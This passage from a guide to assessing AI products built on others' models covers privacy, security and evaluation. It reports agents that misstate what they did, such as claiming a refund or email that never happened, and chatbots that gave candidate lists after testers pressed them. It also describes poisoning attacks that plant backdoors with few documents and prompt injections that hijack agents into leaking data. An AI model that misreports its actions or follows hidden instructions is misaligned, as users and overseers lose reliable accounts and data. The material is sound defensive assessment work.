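and the same with the two training sets exchanged. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually achieve this by capping the influence of each example on the weights and adding random noise. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a membership test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of outsiders can correctly flag at most about 2.7 per cent of members. With ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000, so the guarantee means little at that false-alarm rate. A developer that advertises differential privacy should therefore state ε and δ, and what counts as one record. If a phone number appears in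 50 records, protecting each record separately does not give the number the same protection.

In the 2018 experiments by Carlini and colleagues, differential privacy was the only remedy that eliminated memorisation, though it made the models somewhat less useful. It also makes training more expensive. Differential privacy is therefore easier to justify for fine-tuning on medical records than for pretraining on the public web.

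Developers might prefer to delete a person's data from a finished model, especially when that person asks for erasure. Wei and colleagues tried three methods of doing this, known as unlearning, on their largest model. All three also degraded the model's recall of data about similar people that it was supposed to keep, and none matched a model trained without the deleted data. Nazare and colleagues cite research in which a fact deleted in English usually survived in other languages, so a developer that claims to have erased someone's data should test the model in several languages.

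Builders can't change the pretraining data, but they can decide how long to keep prompts. A product with 10,000 conversations a day holds 3.65 million if it keeps prompts for a year, and 300,000 if it keeps them for 30 days. The shorter period leaves less evidence for investigating complaints and monitoring conversations for misuse. A builder can keep the few conversations it is investigating for longer and delete the rest on schedule. It also has to check how long the model's developer keeps the prompts sent to it.

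## Finding security vulnerabilities

Security testing differs from testing for bias or accidental leaks because someone may be deliberately looking for the failure. An attacker who finds an input that causes a fault can use that input repeatedly, so a fault can be a security risk even if it affects only one ordinary conversation in a million.

### What to protect, and from whom

A threat model is a written account of what is worth protecting, who might attack it, by what route and with what result. Palia and colleagues recommend settling these points before choosing a test, along with the trust boundaries, the places where material from outsiders reaches software that the organisation relies on. For the loan summariser, a threat model might begin like this:

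| Worth protecting | Possible attacker | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other applicants' files | A fraudster who applies for a loan | Instructions hidden in an uploaded document | The summary includes a stranger's account number |
| The loan decision | An applicant with missed payments | The same | The summary leaves the missed payments out |
| The model's behaviour | Someone who publishes web pages | The developer's training data | The model misbehaves when a certain phrase appears |
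| The bank's computers | A dishonest supplier | A plug-in or a file of weights | The supplier's program runs inside the bank |
| The service and its budget | Anyone with an account | Huge numbers of requests | The service stops, or the bill soars |

The upload page is this product's most exposed boundary. Applicants, whom the bank doesn't control, supply everything uploaded there, and the model reads it together with the builder's instructions. The builder can test this route but can do little about poisoned web pages in the pretraining data, because only the developer chooses that data.

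### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means adding material to a model's training data to change the model's behaviour. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in its input, and then does what the attacker chose. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so they are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

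Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a project by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, mostly giving larger models proportionally more data. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

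The attack worked on all four model sizes with 250 documents and on none with 100. In the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the training data. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference there either.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and it does limited damage. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model send out private data.

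In a follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour, issuing a command to download and run an attacker's program. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights and poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data, about 500,000 documents. They then trained the models further, on clean data, as agents that issue commands on a user's computer. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of requests. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, it did so for 10.5 per cent.

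Smaller numbers of poisoned documents had much less effect. In five runs with 250 documents, the finished agents never produced the command. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the smallest model produced it 0.6 per cent of the time, the middle one 20.8 per cent and the largest 0.8 per cent. Each of these percentages comes from a single training run, and the models had different amounts of clean data, so the pattern may be noise. But an assessor should not assume that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor.

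The proportion of clean data can also matter. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), an attack using 1,500 poisoned fine-tuning examples had a peak success rate of 42 to 62 per cent at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples. With fewer poisoned examples, too much clean data weakened the attack. But training the small model Gemma-3-4b-it on 15,000 poisoned examples alone gave a success rate of 0 per cent.

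An attacker also has to get the poison into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a comment posted on a random web page would end up there. The researchers simulated the comments on stored copies of pages and multiplied three probabilities: that the page has comments, that the text survives extraction from the page, and that the page passes the developer's quality filters.

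0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training data would have to try about 190,000 pages, which the researchers think is feasible with automated posting. The filters would stop nearly all of an attacker's comments, but developers can't rely on them because the attacker needs so few to get through.

It is unclear whether larger models are more at risk. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data and found that the backdoor was stronger in larger models. Graf and colleagues, who tried to make models favour one company over another, found that larger models lost more of the effect during later training. The two teams taught different behaviours to mostly small models, so neither trend reliably predicts what would happen in the leading models.

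Anthropic argues that data poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data after the attacker has committed to it. That advantage depends on the inspection finding the poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried several filters. Most versions found none of the poisoned examples, and the best one missed most of them. *TraceGuard* (2026) explains why such filters become less effective over time. Once a detector relies on a feature of poisoned examples, attackers can design examples without it. Developers should therefore also record where their data came from and give less weight to anonymous web text. For fine-tuning, a builder can often use only examples from people it can identify.

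### Altered weights and unsafe components

A builder may download a model's weights, software libraries, plug-ins and connectors to other services, and any of these can carry an attack. Some file formats for weights can contain code that runs when someone opens the file, so a builder should prefer formats that store only numbers. A digital signature can confirm that a file is the one its publisher released, but not that the publisher trained the model on clean data.

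Altered weights are hard to detect by testing. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, against 58.3 for the clean model. Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes a test in which researchers plant a backdoor, fine-tune the model on clean examples of the same task, and then fine-tune it on programming and mathematics. They can check for the backdoor after each stage because they know the trigger, whereas a builder who downloads a model does not.

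The builder can keep a list of every component, its source and its version, and install updates only after testing them. New components should run without access to the network or to customer files until the builder knows what access they need. Barrett and colleagues also ask developers to protect their own model weights.

### Instructions hidden in content

A prompt injection is an input that makes a model act in ways the product's builder did not intend. A user can type one, or someone can hide one in content that the model reads for the user, such as an email, a CV or a web page. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the American standards institute NIST, calls hidden injections against AI agents "agent hijacking" and considers many agents vulnerable to them.

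The weakness arises because an LLM receives the builder's instructions and the applicant's bank statement as one sequence of tokens and predicts what should follow from all of it. The builder can mark where the statement begins, and the developer can train the model to ignore commands inside it, but the model may still follow them. By contrast, a programmer working with an ordinary database can separate commands from data so strictly that nothing a customer types in the name field will run as a command.

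Each kind of input that a model accepts gives attackers another route for injecting instructions. A filter that searches text for suspicious instructions won't find words in a photograph or recording unless the product first converts them to text, and the conversion may miss something that the model picks up. Hidden instructions in images, audio and video are an increasingly practical and mostly undefended route, according to the security company Invicti's account of the 2026 guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software risks. Web pages can also change after the builder has finished testing. If the product saves an injection in its memory or in a collection of documents that it searches, the injection can outlast the conversation and affect every later answer that draws on that source.

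The damage from a prompt injection depends on the product's tools and permissions. Suppose a hidden instruction always works on the loan summariser. If the model can read only one applicant's file and can only return text, the worst result is a false summary of that file. If it can search every file, the summary may contain other people's account numbers. If it can also send email, those numbers can leave the bank before anyone reads the summary. The model is the same in each case, which is why Palia and colleagues warn that injection tests on a model don't establish whether a product keeps data confidential.

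Testers can place harmless instructions, such as one to add an invented code word to the summary, in every kind of content that the product accepts. They should then check what the product did as well as what the model wrote. For example, they should check the outgoing mail, because an agent's answer may mention an email that the agent never sent or omit one that it did send.

### From 2 per cent to 64 per cent

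Suppose testers attack the loan summariser 200 times and succeed 4 times, which is 2 per cent. The chance that an attacker with 50 independent tries succeeds at least once is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 per cent. The 2 per cent is itself uncertain. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.55 to 5 per cent, so the chance over 50 tries could be anywhere from about 24 to 92 per cent.

Tries are seldom independent, however. In one of the models that Hu and colleagues trained, the rare trigger worked in 3.96 per cent of single tries. If tries were independent, 32 of them would have produced at least one success for 73 per cent of requests, but the actual figure was 20 per cent. The trigger worked about one time in five on those requests and failed in all 32 tries on the rest.

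Successes concentrated in a few requests are reassuring only if the attacker can't choose which request to send. Suppose the 200 attempts on the summariser consisted of 50 different documents with 4 tries each, and all 4 successes came from one document. Repeating any of the other 49 might never work, but an attacker who found the document that worked could succeed almost every time.

Attackers also learn from their failures, so the tenth try may be better than the first, and the formula then underestimates their chance of success. A measured rate therefore applies only to the attack the testers used. "Two per cent" means little unless the report also describes the test, for example as "four successes in 200 attempts, by two testers who had three days and could not see the product's instructions", so that readers can compare the testers with a real attacker. CAISI recommends that evaluations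 adapt too, because a system that resists known attacks may have other weaknesses.

### Automated tests, hired attackers and bounties

A company can use software to look for weaknesses, hire experts to attack the product (expert red-teaming), or offer a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for each weakness they report.

| Method | What it finds best | What it tends to miss | What its figures mean |
|---|---|---|---|
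| Automated testing | Known attacks, and old faults that return in a new version | Attacks that nobody has put into the test set | A success rate for those attacks |
| Expert red-teaming | New attacks, and attacks that combine several steps | Whatever the team lacks the time, skill or permission to try | Proof that a weakness exists |
| Bug bounty | Unexpected faults in the live product | Faults that the company doesn't pay for | A number of reports, usually without the number of attempts |

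*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a month-long competition in which expert red-teamers made 1.8 million attacks on agents that used 22 leading models. More than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3.3 per cent. The organisers then used the data to build a benchmark, on which attacks succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time against every agent they tested. The 3.3 per cent includes the experts' failed experiments, while the benchmark starts from what they had learned. The benchmark figure is therefore more relevant to a company worried about skilled attackers.

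Competitions like this combine the skill of hired experts with the many participants of a bounty program. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one that CAISI ran with the security company Gray Swan and other partners, and calls such competitions a unique way to assess how systems hold up under attack. Few builders can afford one, but a small builder could hire experts for a week before launch, turn each successful attack into an automated test, and run those tests on every new version.

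A bug bounty is more useful after launch, when outsiders can reach the real product. The company should interpret a month without reports cautiously, because it may not know how many people, if any, looked for vulnerabilities. The bounty's rules also affect what people report. If the rules exclude prompt injection, people who find such an attack have little reason to report it.

### What training can fix, and what needs limits

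Developers can reduce weaknesses in how a model responds by training it to refuse more harmful requests, disregard commands inside documents, and resist attacks that red teams have already found. This lowers the success rate of attacks but does not guarantee that the next one will fail. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises assuming that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and restricting what the model may do and where its outputs can go.

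Other weaknesses lie outside the model. No training will correct a plug-in that copies files to a stranger, an account that can open every loan file, or a product that runs the model's output as code without checking it. For these, the builder needs limits that hold whatever the model writes:

- **Least privilege:** the summariser can open only the file of the applicant in question.
- **Approved destinations:** the product can send email only to addresses inside the bank.
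- **Isolation:** any code that the model writes runs on a separate machine without network access.
- **Confirmation:** a person approves payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.
- **Quotas:** each account can make only a certain number of requests a day.

A quota that limits the attacker to 5 tries instead of 50 lowers the chance of success from 64 to about 10 per cent, if the tries are independent and the attacker can't get around the quota by opening more accounts. Restricting email to approved destinations protects better against theft by email, because the product won't send the data to an outside address even when the injection works. Asking employees to confirm actions is less dependable, because someone who approves 200 requests a day may stop reading them. The bank should therefore reserve confirmation for rare, high-stakes actions.

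Limits on actions also help against backdoors. Hu and colleagues point out that a builder can't remove ordinary file paths from an agent's input without making the agent less useful, but can check each command before it runs. Limits on actions also make an agent less useful. For example, a summariser that can open only one file can't tell the loan officer that the same payslip appears in three other applications.

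### Using the OWASP and NIST lists

In August 2026, OWASP published its latest list of the ten main risks for products built on LLMs. The order below comes from SC Media, and the questions apply the list to the loan summariser.

| Risk | A question for the builder |
|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Can an uploaded document change the summary? |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Can an officer see files without permission? |
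| 3. Excessive agency | Which tools could the product do without? |
| 4. Supply chain | Who made each component, and which version is in use? |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | Who supplied the fine-tuning examples? |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | What stops one account from making a million requests? |
| 7. Misinformation | How often does a summary contradict the file? |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Do the standing instructions contain a password? |
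| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Can the document search return another customer's records? |
| 10. Improper output handling | Does other software act on the summary without checking it? |

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) says the order of its top ten risks combines expert opinion with evidence from thousands of incidents. Prompt injection would not be on the list if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to stop these attacks, so that few successful ones reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if experts overrate the risk. The ranking of excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, has firmer support because expert opinion matches the incident data. Builders should still rank the risks again for their own products, since excessive agency, for example, poses little risk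 in a summariser without tools.

The list also has no separate category for discrimination or for a model's ability to help a user build a weapon, and its ranking doesn't show how many tests are enough or how much risk to accept. It is most useful for catching a threat that a builder's own threat model left out. For particular methods of attack, the builder can consult MITRE ATLAS, which Gipiškis and colleagues describe as a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques against AI and ways to counter them.

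NIST's guidance was still incomplete in late 2026. NIST issued a preliminary draft of its voluntary Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The accounting firm KPMG summarises the profile's three areas as securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and stopping attacks that use AI. The profile sorts the work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The last two are a useful addition to OWASP's list of risks, because a builder also needs to know who will switch the product off after an attack and how to restore altered records. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, describes a January 2026 workshop that collected comments for the next draft.

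NIST also plans to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists planned versions for LLM assistants, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. By the page's update of 20 October 2026, only the version for predictive AI had even an outline, and that version would suit the credit scorer better than the loan summariser. Until the others appear, the builder can apply the general catalogue's controls on access, logging and suppliers to the computers around the model, but will have to design its own tests for prompt injection.

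## How a builder assesses a product made with someone else's model

A builder knows less about the model than its developer does, but knows what the product is for and who will rely on it. The builder can therefore test for failures that the developer could only guess at.

Suppose three organisations rent the same MFM through its developer's API. A council makes a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes to pay their rent. A recruitment firm makes a CV screener. An insurer makes a tool that reads photographs of damaged cars and kitchens and estimates the cost of repair. All three can follow the same steps:

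1. Describe the use and the people it affects.
2. Get the developer's documents and list what is missing.
3. Select the risks that matter for this use.
4. Decide which of the developer's test results still hold.
5. Test the rest in the product.
6. Add controls.
7. Accept the remaining risk, restrict the use or drop it.

### One model with three rankings of risk

A short description of each use is enough for a rough ranking of bias, privacy and security:

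| | Housing benefit chatbot | CV screener | Damage photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Typed questions, often with details of income, illness or debt | CVs written by applicants | Photographs taken by claimants |
| Who acts on the output | The tenant | A recruiter | A claims handler, or nobody if payment is automatic |
| Who else it affects | The tenant's family and landlord | Applicants, who never see it | People in the pictures, and customers who pay for fraud through their premiums |
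| Greatest of the three risks | Privacy | Bias | Security |
| Next | Bias | Security | Privacy |
| Least | Security | Privacy | Bias |

The chatbot's logs hold thousands of accounts of debt and illness, so a leak would be serious. The chatbot may also give worse answers to tenants who write in poor English. An attacker has little else to gain from the chatbot, because it can only read public web pages and return text.

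For the CV screener, bias comes first because the output affects who gets a job, and rejected applicants can't see what went wrong. Security comes next because an applicant could get an interview by hiding an instruction in a CV. Privacy still matters, but less, because recruiters would have read the same CVs anyway.

Claimants have a strong financial motive to fool the insurer's tool with altered photographs or a written instruction placed in the picture. The photographs may also show children, number plates or the inside of a home. Bias is harder to predict, but the tool might underestimate repair costs for older homes if its training data contained few of them, so the insurer should compare its estimates across neighbourhoods.

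These rankings are judgements, and they can change if the product does. If the council lets the chatbot open tenants' files, security becomes the top risk. The table also omits the chatbot's greatest risk, which is that a wrong answer about benefits could leave a tenant without money for rent. A builder that looked only for bias, privacy and security problems would miss it.

### The developer's documents and what they leave out

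According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models, developers must give builders certain documents without being asked. These cover the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its technical specifications, what a builder needs to connect it, and the type, origin and selection of its training and test data. Because of the exemption for openly published models, a builder that downloads one may have only what the developer chose to publish.

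Even complete documents of this kind may not include an error rate for questions about housing benefit. Each builder should therefore write down what it needs to know and can't find. The council needs the date the model's knowledge ends, because benefit rules change. The recruitment firm needs to know which groups and which kinds of prompt the developer's bias tests covered. The insurer needs to know whether anyone tested how the model handles instructions that appear in photographs.

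### Selecting risks by use

Published lists of AI risks range from ten entries to more than a thousand. Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM find that such lists define risks adequately but give builders little or no help in choosing among them. Benchmarks don't provide this help either, because they mostly measure a model without regard to its use. A low rate of false summaries may be harmless when a model summarizes film reviews for casual readers but serious when it summarizes legal contracts.

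Their 2025 framework starts from how the model is used and divides a product into six parts that can each bring risks: the field (such as hiring), the specific problem to solve, the circumstances of use, the data, the model and the prompt. A builder that has already identified the model's own risks can reuse that work for its next product and concentrate on the new parts.

For a trial version, the researchers took five risks from IBM's list: false statements, toxic output, prompt injection, restrictions in the model's terms of use, and personal information in data. A panel of five AI risk researchers, one of them an author of the paper, described the conditions under which each risk could arise, 14 in all, and the stage at which someone could check for it. The researchers then turned the conditions into three questionnaires. A product owner can answer the first, which is about the use, before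 anyone has chosen a model. A data scientist answers the second while choosing the model and the third once both the use and the model are settled.

Piorkowski and colleagues use the example of an assistant that answers questions at a visitor centre. The product owner reports that visitors can type anything and see the replies, and that some may be malicious. These answers flag prompt injection as a potential risk. The data scientist checks whether the developer screened the training data for abusive content. If the documents don't cover this, Piorkowski and colleagues would also flag toxic output, because there is no evidence against it. Reviewers then use what the questionnaires recorded about the product and its users to decide which flagged risks matter.

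Treating a missing answer as a potential risk is a good rule for builders, because otherwise the developer that discloses the least would appear to have the safest model. The rest of the framework is largely untested, and the paper reports no trial with real builders. It doesn't explain how to rank the flagged risks, and it excludes harms that don't come from a part of the product, such as lost jobs. The five risks it covers don't include bias in hiring, so the recruitment firm would have to write its own conditions for that.

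The questionnaire asks whether malicious users could send inputs to the model and see its output, which could even mislead that firm. A job applicant never sees the screener's output, but an instruction hidden in a CV can still work. The firm would be safer asking who can give the model content, whether or not they see the output.

### Which of the developer's results still hold

Palia and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, identify six challenges that an assessor faces between naming a risk and making a decision:

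- **Finding the product's own risks.** A tool for clinical notes may write fluently and still leave out a "not".
- **Choosing a suitable test.** A test of a customer service agent may count a completed refund as a success without checking that the customer controlled the account.
- **Separating discovery from frequency.** A successful attack doesn't show how often users will meet the weakness.
- **Checking what happened.** An agent's message that it has issued a refund doesn't prove that any money moved. The evaluator has to look at the account.
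- **Carrying evidence over.** A result for the model may not hold for a product built on it.
- **Having enough evidence for the decision.** To choose between two models, a builder needs matched tests of both. To launch a product, it also needs evidence about users, controls and monitoring.

The list comes from the researchers' experience and earlier literature, checked against 12 kinds of product, and they don't present it as complete.

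Applying evidence from the developer's tests to a product is called evidence transfer, and the builder has to argue that the evidence still applies. The builder lists what is the same in the developer's test and in the product, and what has changed, then asks whether the changes affect the cause of the failure. A product may have the model's weakness but fail at a different rate from the one the developer measured, and the product's controls may prevent the weakness from doing harm.

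Here is how that could work for four invented results from the developer of the shared model:

| Developer's result | Does it hold for the product? |
|---|---|
| The model refuses typed requests for help with weapons | Probably, for typed requests to the same version. Each builder should repeat a few of the tests with its own instructions in place |
| It gives false answers to 3 per cent of general knowledge questions | Not for the chatbot, which answers from the council's web pages |
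| It recommends men and women for interview equally often | Only weakly for the CV screener, because a more realistic prompt can bring a gap back |
| It ignores 98 per cent of instructions hidden in text | Not for the insurer's tool, where the instructions would arrive in photographs |

Only the first result saves a builder much work. The others still help the builder decide what to test, because if hidden text can mislead a model, photographs might too.

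### Voting questions and the choice of interface

A builder also has to check which interface produced a result, as a dispute before the American midterm elections shows. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) announced results for seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the study, and the researchers took their questions word for word from common Google searches.

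In an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact. Answers that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline, made up 5.9 per cent. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained a wrong or outdated fact, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The announcement gives no sample sizes for these rates, so readers can't work out how uncertain they are.

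McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covered the study for the American broadcaster NPR. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

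The objection is plausible in principle. When election officials and other experts rated chatbot answers in 2024, the testers also used developer interfaces. *AI doesn't have all the answers* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reports their acknowledgment that these don't always give the same answers as the web versions. But the nonprofit's comparison, if sound, is direct evidence. To settle this, someone would have to put the same questions to both interfaces on the same days and publish the paired results, since the interfaces could make different errors at similar rates. They would also have to report the model version, the standing instructions and whether web search was on.

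The web results matter most to a voter who uses the Claude website, while the API results matter most to a council that uses Claude through the API. Anthropic's explanation would be bad news for the council, because its product might lack the website's safeguards. Anthropic also said it had updated the default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its replies to people who ask how to vote, but a builder that uses the API has to write and test its own instructions.

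Developers also have less reason than some builders to test such questions heavily. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that about 0.51 per cent of US conversations on Claude.ai concern elections or voting, whereas nearly all conversations on an election office's chatbot would.

Some errors come from the product's sources, and a better model may not correct them. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, a Washington Post analysis of more than 3,000 guides (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), found that the chatbots often went wrong by citing websites with incorrect information. A builder can reduce such errors by restricting the search to official pages and keeping those pages up to date. The builder should also test the product in every language its users write in. In the study that Gardner announced, 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error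 or no answer, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English.

### Nine wrong answers in 600

The council can't take its error rate from a study of voting questions, so it runs a pilot. Benefits officers check a random sample of 600 conversations against the rules and find 9 with an error that could change what the tenant does. That is 1.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.7 to 2.8 per cent. At 40,000 conversations a month, the council should expect about 600 with such an error, with a range of 280 to 1,120.

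Whether 600 is too many depends on how much harm the wrong answers cause. If the chatbot gave library opening hours, 600 wasted trips a month would be a nuisance the council might accept. For housing benefit, the council has to look at the nine errors one by one. Suppose that in six of them the chatbot listed the wrong documents, which would delay the tenant by a few days. In the other three, it told people who qualified for benefit that they didn't, or gave a deadline that was too late. Someone who believed such an answer could lose weeks of benefit and fall behind with the rent.

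Three serious errors in 600 is 0.5 per cent, or 200 a month. The interval is wide, from about 40 to 580, because three cases are very few. All three concerned eligibility or deadlines, which come up in 15 per cent of conversations, or 6,000 a month. The council then has at least these choices:

| Choice | Expected serious errors a month | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot answers everything alone | 200 | No extra staff time |
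| An officer checks each answer on eligibility or deadlines before the tenant sees it | 40, if officers catch four errors in five | 300 hours a month, at three minutes an answer |
| The chatbot refers those questions to the phone line | 60, if phone staff make serious errors in 1 per cent of calls | 6,000 more calls a month |

Under these assumptions, referring questions to the phone line produces more errors than review does, even though it seems more cautious. The council should therefore measure how often its phone staff are wrong before assuming they are safer than the chatbot.

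Review also depends on how well the officers read. Only about one in 30 of the answers they check would contain a serious error, and people who rarely find a mistake may stop looking. The council can test this by adding known wrong answers to the queue and counting how many the officers catch, while making sure that none reaches a tenant. If officers catch 16 of 20, the rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 56 to 94 per cent. They could therefore miss roughly 11 to 87 of 200 serious errors.

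If the council prefers to refer the questions, it has to check that the chatbot still does so when a tenant insists. NPR's testers posed as invented voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, and often after the tester claimed to be in a hurry, four gave some of the voters a list of candidates. An ordinary program that recognises such questions and sends a fixed reply is more dependable than an instruction to the model, though it may miss unusual wordings.

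Before paying for 300 hours of review, the council should also look for the causes of the errors. If all three serious errors came from one outdated web page, correcting that page may remove most of the problem. The council would then have to check a new sample to confirm this.

### Accepting, restricting or dropping the use

Palia and colleagues propose a written record that ties one version of a product and one claim about it to one decision. The builder starts with the decision and the claim it requires, specifies the risk, produces the evidence and states the narrowest claim that the evidence supports. Someone independent then challenges the argument before anyone decides. The full template has 13 groups of fields, from the product's permissions to disagreements among reviewers. A short version for the chatbot might look like this:

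| Entry | Housing benefit chatbot |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to open the chatbot to all tenants |
| Claim required | Fewer than 3 per cent of typed English conversations contain a materially wrong answer |
| Evidence | 9 of 600 random pilot conversations, with an upper limit of 2.8 per cent |
| Judgement | The evidence supports the claim |
| Still unknown | Error rates in other languages, and what tenants did after reading the answers |
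| Action | Open it in English, with officers checking answers on eligibility and deadlines |
| Who accepts the remaining risk | The head of the benefits service |
| Test again if | The model, the web pages or the benefit rules change |

If the council had needed a rate below 2 per cent, the same evidence would have been inconclusive, because the interval includes rates above and below 2 per cent. Palia and colleagues want reviewers to be free to record "insufficient evidence" as the outcome. A record can also show that a claim was badly chosen. The claim here counts a wrong list of documents and a wrong deadline equally, so the council should add a separate claim about serious errors.

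The insurer needs less evidence to restrict the tool. Suppose its testers find one photograph in which a handwritten note reliably raises the estimate. The insurer doesn't need to know how common such notes are, because anyone who learns the trick can repeat it. It could let the tool settle one claim of up to £500 per customer each year and send everything else to a claims handler. Even with a trick that always works, a customer could then gain at most £500 a year without a human check.

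If matched CVs with different names get different scores and the recruitment firm can't remove the gap, it may have to stop scoring applicants and use the model only to extract qualifications for a recruiter. Asking recruiters to review the scores would be a weaker remedy, because they may trust a low score and never open the CV.

Such a record makes a decision easier to check, but it can't make an unsuitable test suitable. Palia and colleagues warn that companies may reward filling in the form more than sound reasoning. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether the record changes tests, controls or decisions. For a low-stakes product, the short version is probably enough.

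### When changing a model brings a developer's duties

According to the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, EU law treats a builder that fine-tunes a model as the model's developer only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission sets an indicative threshold for this, which is that the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

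Suppose the recruitment firm fine-tunes an open model that has 100 billion weights and took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The threshold is then 3 × 10²⁴. If the firm uses 100,000 CVs of about 1,000 tokens each and goes through them once, the fine-tuning takes roughly

6 × 100 billion × 100 million = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations

which is one 50,000th of the threshold. To reach it, the firm would need about 5 trillion tokens.

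The threshold can be much lower if the firm can't find out or estimate the original compute. It is then a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. With the same 100 billion weights, reaching the lower figure would take about 56 billion tokens. That is still more than 500 times what the firm used, but a larger company could reach it. Such a company therefore has good reason to ask the developer for the original compute figure.

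A builder whose changes to a model without systemic risk cross the threshold has to document only those changes and the data used for them. Its copyright policy and public summary of training data also need to cover only that data. If the original model poses systemic risk, the builder takes on all the duties for such models and must notify the European Commission. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the systemic risk.

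A builder can also take on a developer's duties without changing any weights. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU market and a builder still puts the model into a product sold there, then under the guidelines the builder counts as the model's provider, the AI Act's term for whoever is responsible for it. Small firms should check the licence for such an exclusion before they start. For fine-tuning through an API, the Commission decides case by case who made the modification, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

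The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and it expects few current modifications to meet the threshold. A builder can weaken a model's safety training with far less compute than the threshold, as Fraser and colleagues' work on harmless fine-tuning data suggests. The builder should therefore repeat its safety tests after any fine-tuning, even when the modification doesn't give it a developer's duties. Its duties for the product don't depend on this threshold.

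### When the developer does not answer

A small firm has little bargaining power over a developer with millions of customers. If a company of six people builds the photograph tool for the insurer, it is more likely to get a useful answer to a narrow question than to "Is the model safe?". It could ask how many times the developer tested the model with instructions inside photographs and how often the model followed them. It can also offer to keep the answer confidential.

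If no answer comes, the company can fill some of the gaps itself:

| Missing information | What the company can do |
|---|---|
| How often the model is wrong in this use | Check 600 outputs, which takes 50 hours at five minutes each |
| Whether it follows instructions in photographs | Photograph harmless written instructions and see whether the estimate changes |
| How long the developer keeps the photographs | Blur faces and number plates before sending them, and look for a developer that commits to a period in the contract |
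| When the model will change | Rent a fixed version if the developer offers one, and keep the tests ready to run again |
| What the training data contained | Assume that it included personal data, and compare the tool's estimates across neighbourhoods and types of home |
| Whether the model has a backdoor | Limit what the tool can do |

The last two gaps remain even after extensive testing. The company can limit the damage they might cause, but it can't truthfully tell the insurer that it has closed them. It should give the insurer its list of unanswered questions, since the insurer may have more influence with the developer and has to decide whether to accept the risk.

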